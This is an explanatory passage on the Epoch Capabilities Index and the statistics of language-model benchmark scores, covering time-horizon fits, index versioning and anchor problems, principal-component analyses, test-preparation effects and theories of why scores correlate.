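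Ho and colleagues took the models that had both a capability estimate and a time horizon, and fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon on a random 60% of them. On the other 40%, the R² was 0.85. With the horizon in minutes, the line corresponds to

time horizon = exp(3.69 C − 4.58)

By this estimate, the horizon is about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5 (high). It doubles with every 0.19 units of capability, or about 4.5 ECI points, which agrees with Epoch AI's statement that a doubling took roughly 5 points when the index launched.

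Single benchmarks usually predicted METR's horizons less accurately than the index did. Twenty of the 38 had fewer than five models in common with METR's data, and the other 18 had a median R² of 0.62. GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, reached 0.75. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about 10 models. Six benchmarks beat the index, each with at most 13 models, about half as many as the index had. SWE-bench Verified and METR's tasks both involve software, but the benchmark had a negative R², meaning that its predictions were worse than always guessing the average horizon.

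The result is good evidence that the index is more useful than a typical single benchmark, partly because it covers more models. It is weaker evidence that the index can separate models of similar strength. Capability estimates and time horizons both rose quickly between 2023 and 2025, and any two quantities that rise over the same period will correlate strongly. The R² of 0.85 also comes from only about 10 held-out models.

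Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, using the same method and additional internal benchmarks, and this version tracks METR's time horizons even more closely. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* read the values off a published chart and found an R² above 0.99 with the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The fitted line predicted horizons of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR couldn't reliably check predictions this high because its longest task at the time took people 30 hours, and very few took more than 16.

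### What happens when a benchmark is split in two

The Epoch Capabilities Index treats each benchmark as one question, so its results depend on what counts as one benchmark. If a test is split into two halves of similar difficulty, the fit includes two scores per model instead of one, and the test gets about twice the weight even though the models have answered no new questions.

Suppose a model takes three equally steep and equally noisy benchmarks. Its scores on two general tests each imply a capability of 150, and its score on a coding test implies 156 because the model is unusually good at coding. The combined estimate is roughly the average, 152. If we split the coding test in half, the model has four scores that imply 150, 150, 156 and 156, and its estimate rises to 153.

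The Bayesian version has the same problem. It gives each benchmark its own noise level but treats deviations from the curve on different benchmarks as independent. If a model beats the curve on one half of a coding test, it will probably beat it on the other half too, but the fit treats the two results as separate evidence. In the example, the uncertainty would also shrink by about 13%, although we have learned nothing new about the model.

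A field with many popular benchmarks has more influence on the index than a field with one, even if nobody deliberately splits a benchmark. The 2025 data include four separate math benchmarks (GSM8K, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath), while LiveBench, which covers several subjects, enters as a single average.

Ho and colleagues suggest fitting individual questions instead, so that splitting a benchmark would not change the results. But even where question-level data exist, benchmarks with more questions would carry more weight. MMLU has about 16,000 questions, so it could outweigh dozens of smaller tests unless a model gets nearly all of MMLU's questions right or nearly all of them wrong.

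The overall trend doesn't depend heavily on which benchmarks are included. When Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times, the median growth in capability was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 when all the benchmarks were used, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. The estimate for a single model with few scores can change much more than the trend.

They also checked whether the benchmarks that developers choose to report inflate the results. They split benchmarks from 2024 or later into those that a leading developer had reported at least once and those that none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is about 3 ECI points, or two to three months of progress at the average pace. The difference wasn't statistically significant, since random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large.

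### Why scores from different versions don't match

The paper used 38 benchmarks, and Epoch AI's overview listed 41 by June 2026. Each new benchmark or score requires a new joint fit, which can shift the ECI of models whose own scores haven't changed, just as Q's score on Y changed the estimate for S. Epoch AI also says it may revisit the anchors.

Even early versions of the index differed noticeably. The table compares three capability estimates from the 2025 paper, converted to the ECI scale, with values that Epoch AI published later but before the switch to a Bayesian method. The paper's estimates are for the models' high reasoning settings.

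| Model | 2025 paper, converted | Later ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 138 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | 141 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| o3 | 147 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |

No value changed by more than about 2 points, but the gap between o1-mini and o1 doubled from 3 points to 6. If two models' values are taken from different columns, the error could be a large fraction of the difference between the models.

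Two versions of the index can also use the same anchor names for different things. At launch, the index set GPT-5 at medium reasoning to 150. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* (2026) reports that Epoch AI now publishes one value per model, based on the model's best score on each benchmark. If that also applies to the anchor, 150 now represents a somewhat higher capability than it did at launch.

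The same post describes an independent refit that keeps GPT-5 (medium) at 150 but still produces different values from Epoch AI's. The refit uses more benchmarks, drops eight that people find easy, scores each reasoning setting separately, and includes estimates of human performance. Matching two anchor models makes the scales look alike, but scores for other models can still differ because the underlying data differ.

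In the first release of its index, Anthropic assigned 130 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI assigns that score to the June 2024 version, which has the same name. In the 2025 paper, the October version is 0.16 units stronger. If GPT-5 stayed at 150, the mistake would stretch the scale, lowering GPT-4 from 125 to 119 and raising a model that belonged at 174 to 180. Anthropic corrected the anchor in its next release.

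Comparisons between models should therefore use scores from the same release of the same index. This also applies to trends over time. Adding a new model's latest ECI to a list saved a year earlier can make progress look faster or slower than it was, so the saved scores need replacing whenever Epoch AI refits the index.

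## How far one factor accounts for the scores

Studies differ in how many factors they keep, but in all of them one component is much larger than the rest. Its size alone doesn't establish that a single ability separates one current model from another, because the choice of models or tests can produce a large first component even when no such ability exists.

### Two ways to inflate a variance share

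Suppose five tests are completely unrelated among models released in the same year. All the correlations are 0, and PC1's share is 20%, the lowest possible for five tests. Now pool equal numbers of models from an early year and a late year, with the late models ahead by d standard deviations on every test. The gap between the groups adds d²/4 to each test's variance and to the covariance of each pair, so a correlation of r within each year becomes

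pooled correlation = (r + d²/4) / (1 + d²/4)

With r = 0 and d = 4, the pooled correlation is 0.8 and PC1's share rises to 84%. That share describes the pooled sample accurately, since the early models are worse on every test. But a model that beats its contemporaries on one test is still no more likely to beat them on another.

Including several similar tests can also raise the share. If one mathematics test and one test from each of three other subjects all correlate at 0.3, PC1's share is about 48%. Adding four more mathematics tests that correlate at 0.9 with the first and with each other, but still at 0.3 with the other subjects, raises the share to 62%, although the tests cover no new subject. PC1 is now mostly a mathematics score, accounting for 90% of the variance on each mathematics test and only 17% on each of the others. Readers can detect this from the uneven weights, so a study's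 weights can be as informative as its variance share.

### What remains after removing the time trend

Krakauer tried to separate the general factor from the effect of release dates. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line of score against release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. Release date accounted for from 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K to 72% on GPQA Diamond.

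In the core set of 19 models and five benchmarks, removing the steady rise in scores over time lowered PC1's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, with a mean of 0.71, and parallel analysis supported only one component. With four benchmarks and 22 models, the share fell from 93% to 81%. Most of the general factor therefore doesn't come from the rise in scores over time.

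The 77% probably still overstates how similar one generation's abilities are. A straight line can't fully remove progress that speeds up or slows down, and the remainder affects all the benchmarks. Models released in the same month can also differ greatly in size, and small models tend to be worse than large ones at nearly everything.

Krakauer also ran the analysis separately for four periods, using MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval:

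| Period | Models | Mean correlation | PC1's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2019 – Feb 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| Mar 2023 – Mar 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| Apr – Sep 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From Sep 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In the last period, which begins with the first reasoning models, the first component is only 1.8 times as large as the second, compared with 15 times in 2023 and early 2024. Krakauer thinks a second factor may have emerged that separates tests that reward a long search for an answer from tests that reward broad recall.

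Four models are far too few to establish this, as Krakauer acknowledges. Random scores for four models on four tests would give PC1 a share of about 60% on average, so 64% is hardly evidence of anything. Saturation may also have weakened the correlations. The best models of late 2024 had little room left to improve on tests such as GSM8K, and when real differences are that small, noise makes up more of the variation.

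The general factor also stays large when the old models remain in the sample. Krakauer added models one at a time in order of release and recalculated the components at each step. PC1's share of the variance in the four benchmarks peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and was still 93.3% at the end. A statistical test found a significant break in early 2024, but the test's p-value isn't reliable because each step reuses almost all the models from the step before. The wide gap between old and new models keeps PC1's share high, so the high share doesn't rule out specialization among the newest models.

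#### Is there a second ability underneath?

The second component accounts for 7% of the variance in the core set. It contrasts GSM8K and HumanEval with GPQA Diamond and MATH, a difference Krakauer describes as execution versus reasoning.

After removing PC1, Krakauer found that the ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, with seven of them negative, and took this as a sign of specialization hidden by the general factor. But the arithmetic of removing PC1 would produce almost the same average by itself. PC1 weights the five tests nearly equally, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. When five equally variable quantities always add up to zero, their correlations average exactly −0.25.

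The pattern of correlations is better evidence than their average. With the time trend removed but PC1 left in, GSM8K correlates with HumanEval at 0.90 and MATH with GPQA Diamond at 0.86, but GSM8K correlates with GPQA Diamond at only 0.47. Some of these relationships changed between periods, though. When Krakauer removed PC1 separately in each period, the remaining correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 0.13 for models from mid-2024.

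GSM8K and HumanEval are also the easier tests, so a single ability could produce this contrast, as it could with PC2 in the base models that Ruan and colleagues studied. A contrast between tests of similar difficulty, or between models from different developers, would be harder to explain with a single ability.

### The "Claudiness" component

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reported a contrast between developers. The analysis used the data behind the ECI, restricted to benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. It kept the best score when a model had been tested at several reasoning settings. It then converted scores to log odds and filled in each missing score with a weighted average from the five most similar models.

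PC1 accounted for about half the variance, well below Krakauer's 90%, probably in part because the sample leaves out the older benchmarks and many early models. All the weights were positive. The 12 largest ranged only from 0.19 to 0.30, on tests as different as doctoral-level science questions, programming, video games and computer-aided design. If a cluster of similar tests had driven PC1, the weights would have been much more uneven, so PC1 looks fairly general despite its smaller share of the variance.

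The second component had these main weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight on PC2 |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer desktop | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer desktop | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
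| VPCT | Predicting simple physical events from images | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |

Models that score high on this component are relatively good at acting over many steps and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. It got its name because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, but "Claude versus GPT" would describe it equally well, since the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Principal components are uncorrelated, so this one doesn't measure overall strength, and the five lowest included both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o mini.

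In Epoch AI's parallel analysis, the first component was clearly larger than chance would produce, the second was borderline, and the others looked like noise.

The method used to fill in missing scores may have made the second component look stronger than it is. The models most similar to a Claude model are often other Claude models, so a missing Claude score would be estimated largely from theirs. If one version was unusually good at office tasks, the method could assign high scores to versions that were not tested on them. The five Claude models also don't provide five independent pieces of evidence, since two are versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released a few months apart.

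### Errors that follow the developer

The one-number model's errors fit the same pattern. When Ho and colleagues compared predicted with actual scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images as well as text, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for multimodal tasks. It doesn't independently confirm the Claudiness component, because both analyses draw on Epoch AI's benchmark collection. But this comparison is based on errors in scores that models actually received, so filled-in values can't have caused the result.

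Such an error does not always reflect a useful skill, because a developer may have optimized for a particular benchmark. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. That would raise those models' ECI values and make them seem closer in capability to proprietary models than they are.

Newer models are a better test of whether the Claude pattern was a coincidence. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models had scored above their general score on software in most generations, including recent ones. The mathematics gap may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within 1 point of their general score, closer than earlier versions.

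### Indices for a single field

Those comparisons use separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. In *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI calculates each one by keeping the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed at their values in the general index and re-estimating the models' capabilities using only scores from that field. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160, but less well on other benchmarks.

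The cybersecurity index works differently because the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI adds 34 of them and refits the whole model before estimating the cybersecurity scores.

The field indexes can't show whether AI has improved faster at mathematics than at software, because each one sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so they all rise at about the same overall pace. A sudden large improvement by one model in one field would still be visible in that field's index.

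Using the same two anchors in every field can also distort the comparison between a model's field score and its general score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet performs on software like a typical model at 133, and GPT-5 like one at 149. The index would stretch this 16-point gap to 20 points. A model with a true level of 165 in every field would then get a software index of 170 and look like a software specialist. The two models are an awkward pair of anchors because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the five highest models on the Claudiness component and GPT-5 was among the five lowest. Comparing two models on the same field index is safer, because stretching the scale doesn't change their order.

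Field indices are also noisier than the general one, because a model needs results on only two benchmarks in a field to get a score. Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from the model's benchmark results, with repeats allowed, and recalculating its capability. With only two results, half of those samples consist of one benchmark counted twice.

#### GPT-6 Astra

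A model can have the highest general index without leading in every domain. In September 2026, Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, the highest at the time, with a record 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher on software, at 167.

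The two models therefore rank in opposite orders on the two indices. On a software benchmark with a slope as shallow as WeirdML's, and with both models near the middle of its range, Astra would lead Fable 5.1 by about 4 percentage points based on the overall scores but trail it by about 6 based on the software scores. The overall order also depends on which benchmarks Epoch AI includes, since adding enough software benchmarks would put Fable 5.1 ahead.

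These values predate the November switch to the Bayesian version, and they had begun to shift before then. In the 23 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave Fable 5.1 a score of 166, up from 164 five weeks earlier, with Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first place. That 2-point change is as large as Astra's original lead.

### Why humans don't fit on one scale

Most people find the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI easy and score close to chance on doctoral-level science questions, while many language models do the opposite. No single scale can represent both patterns. The ECI formula gives each benchmark one difficulty, and a test-taker's expected score is above 50% only if its capability exceeds that difficulty. People's scores would therefore require the puzzles to be less difficult than the science questions, and those models' scores would require the reverse, so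 the formula cannot fit both groups.

The independent refit of the index with human baselines first avoided this problem by leaving out eight benchmarks that people find easy. A later version kept all the benchmarks and gave each test-taker four abilities instead of one:

expected score = g + (1 − g) σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Here θ₁ to θ₄ are the four abilities, a₁ to a₄ are the benchmark's weights on them, d is its difficulty, and g is the expected score from guessing. The weights are all positive, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. Because benchmarks weight the abilities differently, the puzzles can now be easier than the science questions for people but harder for a language model.

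The researchers named the four abilities after the benchmarks most closely tied to each:

- Fluid intelligence depends on abstract and visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and VPCT.
- Scientific knowledge and reasoning depends on GPQA, FrontierMath, and chemistry and biology questions.
- Agentic capability depends on long tasks, such as freelance projects and software repairs.
- Legacy question answering depends on older tests that are now mostly saturated.

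In August 2026, the best models were ahead of every human group, including committees of experts, on the science axis. On the agentic axis, they had roughly caught up with skilled generalists. On the puzzle axis, they were probably ahead of average people but still behind experts. A single capability number would average these very different results.

The exact number of abilities is much less certain than the need for more than one. Only 6% of the score matrix is filled, with about six scores per test-taker, and many combinations of abilities and weights fit such sparse data equally well. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs produced different axes. The researchers required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every ability, and favored solutions in which each new release in a model family improved on the last. With these assumptions, the runs agreed on the axes, but four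 of the ten still placed the human groups differently. In those four, the best models were still below the average person on the puzzle axis.

The four-ability model predicted left-out scores far better than a one-ability model of the same data. But the data include human scores and benchmarks that people find easy, which one scale can't fit by design, so the comparison doesn't show that four abilities are needed to explain differences among language models alone. Human scores are hard to fit because people acquire their skills very differently, and a language model built or trained in an unusual way could be hard to fit too. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field.

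### Distant models and close rivals

How much this matters depends on how far apart two models are in ECI. In cross-validation, the original one-number fit was off by about 10 percentage points on individual scores. The table uses that error to estimate roughly how likely the model with the higher ECI is to also score higher on a given benchmark. It assumes a benchmark with WeirdML's slope, two models equally far above and below its difficulty, and independent, normally distributed errors.

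| Difference in ECI | Expected difference in score | Chance that the higher-ranked model scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 percentage points | 61% |
| 5 | 10 percentage points | 76% |
| 10 | 20 percentage points | 92% |
| 20 | 38 percentage points | Over 99% |

A 20-point difference, such as that between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, outweighs almost any specialization on an unsaturated test. One number is therefore enough to rank models this far apart, and would be even if PC1 accounted for only half the variance among recent models.

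With a 2-point difference, the higher-ranked model would lose on about two out of five such benchmarks. A steeper benchmark separates the models better, and with ARC-AGI's slope the chance that the higher-ranked model wins rises to 77%. But some errors are systematic. If the higher-ranked model belongs to a family that is consistently weak in some field, it may lose on most benchmarks in that field, however many are collected.

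Models with similar scores can be hard to rank even on general capability. Epoch AI put Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6, with a 90% interval from 142.6 to 147.3. It put o3, released about two weeks later, at 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5. The overlap leaves real doubt about which model ranks higher, though it doesn't show that they are equal. More data would narrow the intervals but wouldn't remove the differences in performance between fields.

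Those differences can occur within a single kind of work. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on long office assignments. Astra did better overall and analyzed better, but Sol presented its results better than any other model. For choosing between models this close, scores on tests that resemble the intended work are more useful than a small lead on the general index.

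## Why the scores rise and fall together

Large models trained on a lot of text beat small ones on almost every test, and that alone could make scores on all the tests correlate. The general factor has several other possible explanations, and more than one can be true. The table shows what each would predict if it were the only cause.

| Explanation | Prediction if it were the only cause |
|---|---|
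| Training compute and model size | Tests stop correlating among models with equal compute |
| Shared training data and methods | A model with very different training breaks the pattern |
| Progress over time | Tests stop correlating among models of the same date |
| Training aimed at the tests | Differences between models vanish once all get the same preparation |
| Overlap among the skills that tests sample | Improving one skill raises only the tests that use it |
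| Skills that help each other develop | Improving one skill early in training raises the others later |
| A real general ability | Gains extend to new tests that have no specific skill in common with the old ones |

Progress over time can't be the only cause, since PC1 still explained 77% of the variance in Krakauer's core set after he removed the time trend. The other explanations are harder to separate.

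### Capability and compute

Ruan and colleagues had found that PC1 rises with the logarithm of training compute within a model family. Ho and colleagues fitted the same kind of line to their own capability scale:

C = k log F + b

Here C is capability, F is the number of operations used in training, and the logarithm is natural. The slope k is the gain from extra compute. The offset b reflects how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, so better data or training methods raise it. Across the industry, compute grew while methods improved, which makes their effects hard to separate. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k only within model families that each used a single training recipe.

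Three families had enough data, with four models each. The slope was 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, with an average of 0.168. At the average slope, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability, or 9 ECI points.

With k fixed, each model's capability and compute give its b. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. (Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's outputs, because their own compute understates what went into them.) The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

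e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This estimate is very uncertain because k is in the exponent. Using one family's slope at a time gives a factor of 5 for LLaMA, 4 for Llama 2 and 20 for Llama 3.1, and the confidence intervals span 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues distrust the low Llama 3.1 slope but found no good reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the highest b at each date, instead of the highest capability, the central estimate rose to 9. They also assumed that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, but didn't have the data to check this.

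The fit behind the capability scale uses no information about compute, so the straight lines are evidence that compute raises scores across many benchmarks. But compute can't explain everything. Frontier capability grew by about 0.55 units a year, and by the central estimate 0.3 of that would have happened without extra compute. Two models with equal compute but different values of b will tend to differ on all the benchmarks, which also makes the scores correlate.

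### Does the general factor just measure size?

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that general factors are largely stand-ins for model size. Factor analysis extracts the variation that scores share, but it cannot show whether that variation comes from an ability or from the number of parameters. The thesis cites Burnell and colleagues, whose comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and Ilić and Gignac, who found that size explained 25% of the variance in their general factor.

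A simple calculation shows how much size would have to explain. Suppose every test correlates with log size at a, and the tests have nothing else in common. Any two tests then correlate at a². If the observed correlation r is higher than that, the part left after holding size constant is

(r − a²) / (1 − a²)

The 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard had an average correlation of 0.64. To produce that correlation alone, model size would need to explain 64% of the variance on a typical task. It explained between 12%, on puzzles about who is lying, and 52%, on spotting funny misspellings of names. In the thesis, the average correlation was still 0.48 after the effect of size was removed from each task. The partial correlation formula gives the same result if size explains about 31% of the variance on each task.

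Some of the correlation that remains after removing the effect of parameter count could still come from compute, because a developer can also use more compute by training a small model for longer. Llama 3 8B has roughly a ninth of the parameters of Llama 2 70B, but it took about as much compute to train and performs about as well.

The thesis then builds size into the factor model. It first undoes the S-shaped curve in each task's scores, allowing for lucky guesses. The rest is an ordinary factor model of the transformed scores, except that each capability now depends partly on size:

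capability = w log n + remainder

where n is the number of parameters and w is how strongly size affects that capability. Two models of the same size can therefore still differ in capability. The model has five capabilities. One of the three largest covers counting and simple parsing, another covers sarcasm and common-sense judgments, and the third covers keeping track of many steps. Scores on the third start to rise only in larger models.

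Adding size improved the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which balance a statistical model's fit against its number of parameters, as expected if size helps to predict scores. The ordinary fit indices got slightly worse, with the CFI falling from 0.984 to 0.978. The thesis concludes that the general factor is "illusory", but this is too strong, since undoing the S-shaped curve splits the dominant factor even without size in the model. The capabilities can also correlate, so there could still be a general factor.

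A prediction test gives better evidence about size. For each task, the thesis estimated capabilities from the other 18, fitted them to the lower-scoring 80% of models, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The mean squared error on the transformed scores was 1.16 for the new model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The new model's lead over principal components wasn't statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. But both methods were far more accurate than size alone, so the tasks share a lot that parameter count doesn't capture.

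### Training for the test

Developers can raise scores without seeing the test questions, by using knowledge about the tests during training. They might add question-and-answer data, rewrite ordinary text as questions, or choose the mix of training data that gives the best benchmark scores. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studies the effects of this practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but it makes models hard to compare.

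They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and fitted

accuracy = α max(0, log F − c) + θN + r

where F is training compute, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and c is the point at which scores begin to rise above it. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention such practices, and 0 for earlier ones. The newer models' advantage at equal compute is therefore θ.

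They then fine-tuned every model on the same data and tested it again. The data was about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks for the multiple-choice tests, and about 600,000 problems for mathematics. The table gives θ in percentage points. "Cloze" means that the model never sees a list of options, and its answer is the option it rates as the most probable continuation of the question.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After equal fine-tuning |
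|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU, multiple choice | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| MMLU, cloze | 0.8 | – |
| ARC, multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| ARC, cloze | 0.1 | – |
| HellaSwag, multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag, cloze | 1.2 | – |

Giving the older and newer models equal preparation removed almost all of the newer models' advantage. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also created a similar advantage by fine-tuning only some copies of the older models. Those copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K.

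The newer models may have originally led on GSM8K because they had a real skill that the older models lacked until they were trained on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems. The multiple-choice results are harder to explain that way. The ARC and HellaSwag questions are the same in the multiple-choice and cloze formats, yet the newer models lead only in multiple choice. They seem to be better at answering multiple-choice questions without knowing more. Leaked questions are also an unlikely explanation, since a model that had memorized the answers should do better in the cloze format too.

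Fine-tuning also reduced the differences between model families. Before it, Qwen 1.5 looked much better than Llama 2 for its compute, and Pythia did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three showed nearly the same relationship between compute and accuracy. The improvement since November 2023 in the best accuracy available at each level of compute was also only about one-sixth as large after fine-tuning.

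Test preparation affects the efficiency estimate of Ho and colleagues, because their b includes any gain that doesn't come from compute. If half of the yearly rise in b came from preparation, the compute needed for a given level of real ability would fall by a factor of 2.4 a year instead of 6. Nobody knows the actual proportion for frontier models, because the fine-tuning experiments used open models from 2024 or earlier, and outsiders often can't fine-tune the commercial models at the top of the index.

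### What equal preparation does to the general factor

Test preparation can strengthen or weaken the correlations between test scores. If newer models are better prepared for every test, the scores will correlate more strongly. If one developer prepares its models for mathematics and another for reading comprehension, the scores will correlate less.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) measured the overall effect on 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuning each model separately for each of 24 benchmarks. Fine-tuning raised how often two benchmarks put a typical pair of models in the same order from about 76% of the time (a Kendall's τ of 0.52) to about 88% (0.76). PC1's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%, while PC2's fell from 13% to 7%.

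Uneven preparation seems to weaken the general factor in these models more than shared preparation strengthens it. Some of what looks like specialization, such as one family's strength in mathematics, may only reflect the tasks its developer prepared it for. But the increase may be partly a measurement effect. When an unprepared model scores near chance, its score is mostly noise, and fine-tuning lifts many models out of that range. Zhang and colleagues also dropped six benchmarks because fine-tuning produced anomalies, such as too few models improving.

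After equal preparation, PC1 rose with pretraining compute, and it also seems to reflect how well a model predicts ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues collected Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and Stack Exchange posts from 2025, after all the models had been released, and measured how well each model predicted them. Among base models, the ranking on this text before fine-tuning agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after it (τ = 0.78). Memorized test questions couldn't produce that result. For instruction-tuned models, the agreement was only 0.51, probably because the tuning makes them worse at predicting ordinary text.

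The role of shared data and methods is less clear. Among the 26 Qwen models, PC1 accounted for 93% of the variance after preparation, which is consistent with similar training making abilities rise together. But these models also differ greatly in size, which alone would produce a large first component. Separating the two effects would require training models of the same size on very different data.

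### Correlation without a single cause

The evidence so far does not show whether models have a general ability that increases with compute and better methods.

Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory assumes a large number of small, independent abilities, with each test using some of them. Suppose there are 1,000, all equally variable, and a test score is the sum of the abilities it uses. One test uses 640 of them and another uses 360, both chosen at random. They will have about 230 in common, and the correlation between their scores is

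230 / √(640 × 360) = 0.48

In general, if two tests use fractions p₁ and p₂ of the abilities, they correlate on average at √p₁ × √p₂. This is the product of two loadings, as in Spearman's argument, and each test's loading is the square root of the fraction of abilities it uses. Thomson's model therefore produces the same pattern that Spearman took as evidence for a general factor, although none of its abilities is general. In Thomson's model, the factor only measures how many of the small abilities a test-taker has developed well.

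Language model benchmarks overlap because nearly all of them require a model to read instructions in English and answer in the expected form. The skill of choosing from a list of options, for example, raised scores on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag together.

In mutualism, which the Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, abilities start out independent but help each other grow. A child who reads better learns more mathematics from a textbook, for example. Suppose two abilities would reach levels K₁ and K₂ on their own, and each gets a boost of c times the other. They settle where

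x₁ = K₁ + c x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + c x₁

If K₁ and K₂ are unrelated and equally variable, the final abilities correlate at 2c / (1 + c²). A modest boost of c = 0.3 gives a correlation of 0.55. When many abilities all help each other, they all correlate positively (a positive manifold), and factor analysis will find a general factor even though nothing in the model corresponds to it.

Something similar could happen while a language model trains if better reading helps it learn more from mathematical text. Testing this would require improving one skill partway through training and seeing whether unrelated skills then develop faster. In the fine-tuning experiments, which come close to this test, training on other multiple-choice questions improved scores on ARC and HellaSwag. The improvement seems to come from the shared format, so it's better evidence for overlap than for mutualism.

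Because all of these accounts can explain the same correlations, a table of final scores can't show which is right, but experiments that change one skill at a time could.

### Rating tasks by what they demand

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach, which doesn't use correlations between models. It introduces 18 rubrics for rating, from 0 to 5 or more, how much a question demands abilities or knowledge such as logical reasoning, natural science, or understanding other people's beliefs. For example, the classic puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding beliefs and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

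GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with the consensus of five people. To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions on which no other demand is rated higher, and fit an S-shaped curve of success against demand. The model's ability is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

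Unlike a factor score or an ECI value, that estimate uses no other model's results. The ADeLe Team, the group behind the rubrics, also points out that factor analysis can't find a skill that almost every model in a sample has, or that almost none has, because the skill produces no differences in scores. Reading simple English, for example, may be essential to every benchmark and still never appear as a factor.

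The rubrics also help explain failures that a single score hides. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the task demands more than its ability on the second scale, however strong it is on the third. To predict individual answers, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each of 15 models, using the demand ratings as inputs. They tested each program on kinds of task left out of its training data. Given one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the program assigned a higher chance of success to the first 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model.

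Different causes also raised different abilities. Knowledge depended mostly on model size, while reasoning models gained most in logical and quantitative reasoning, abstraction, and understanding people. Two models could therefore have the same general score for different reasons.

The ratings also support the idea that benchmarks overlap. Across the questions, the demand for abstraction correlated at more than 0.8 with two other demands. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks are said to measure with those their questions demand. By the team's criteria, nine of the benchmarks did not properly measure any of their stated abilities.

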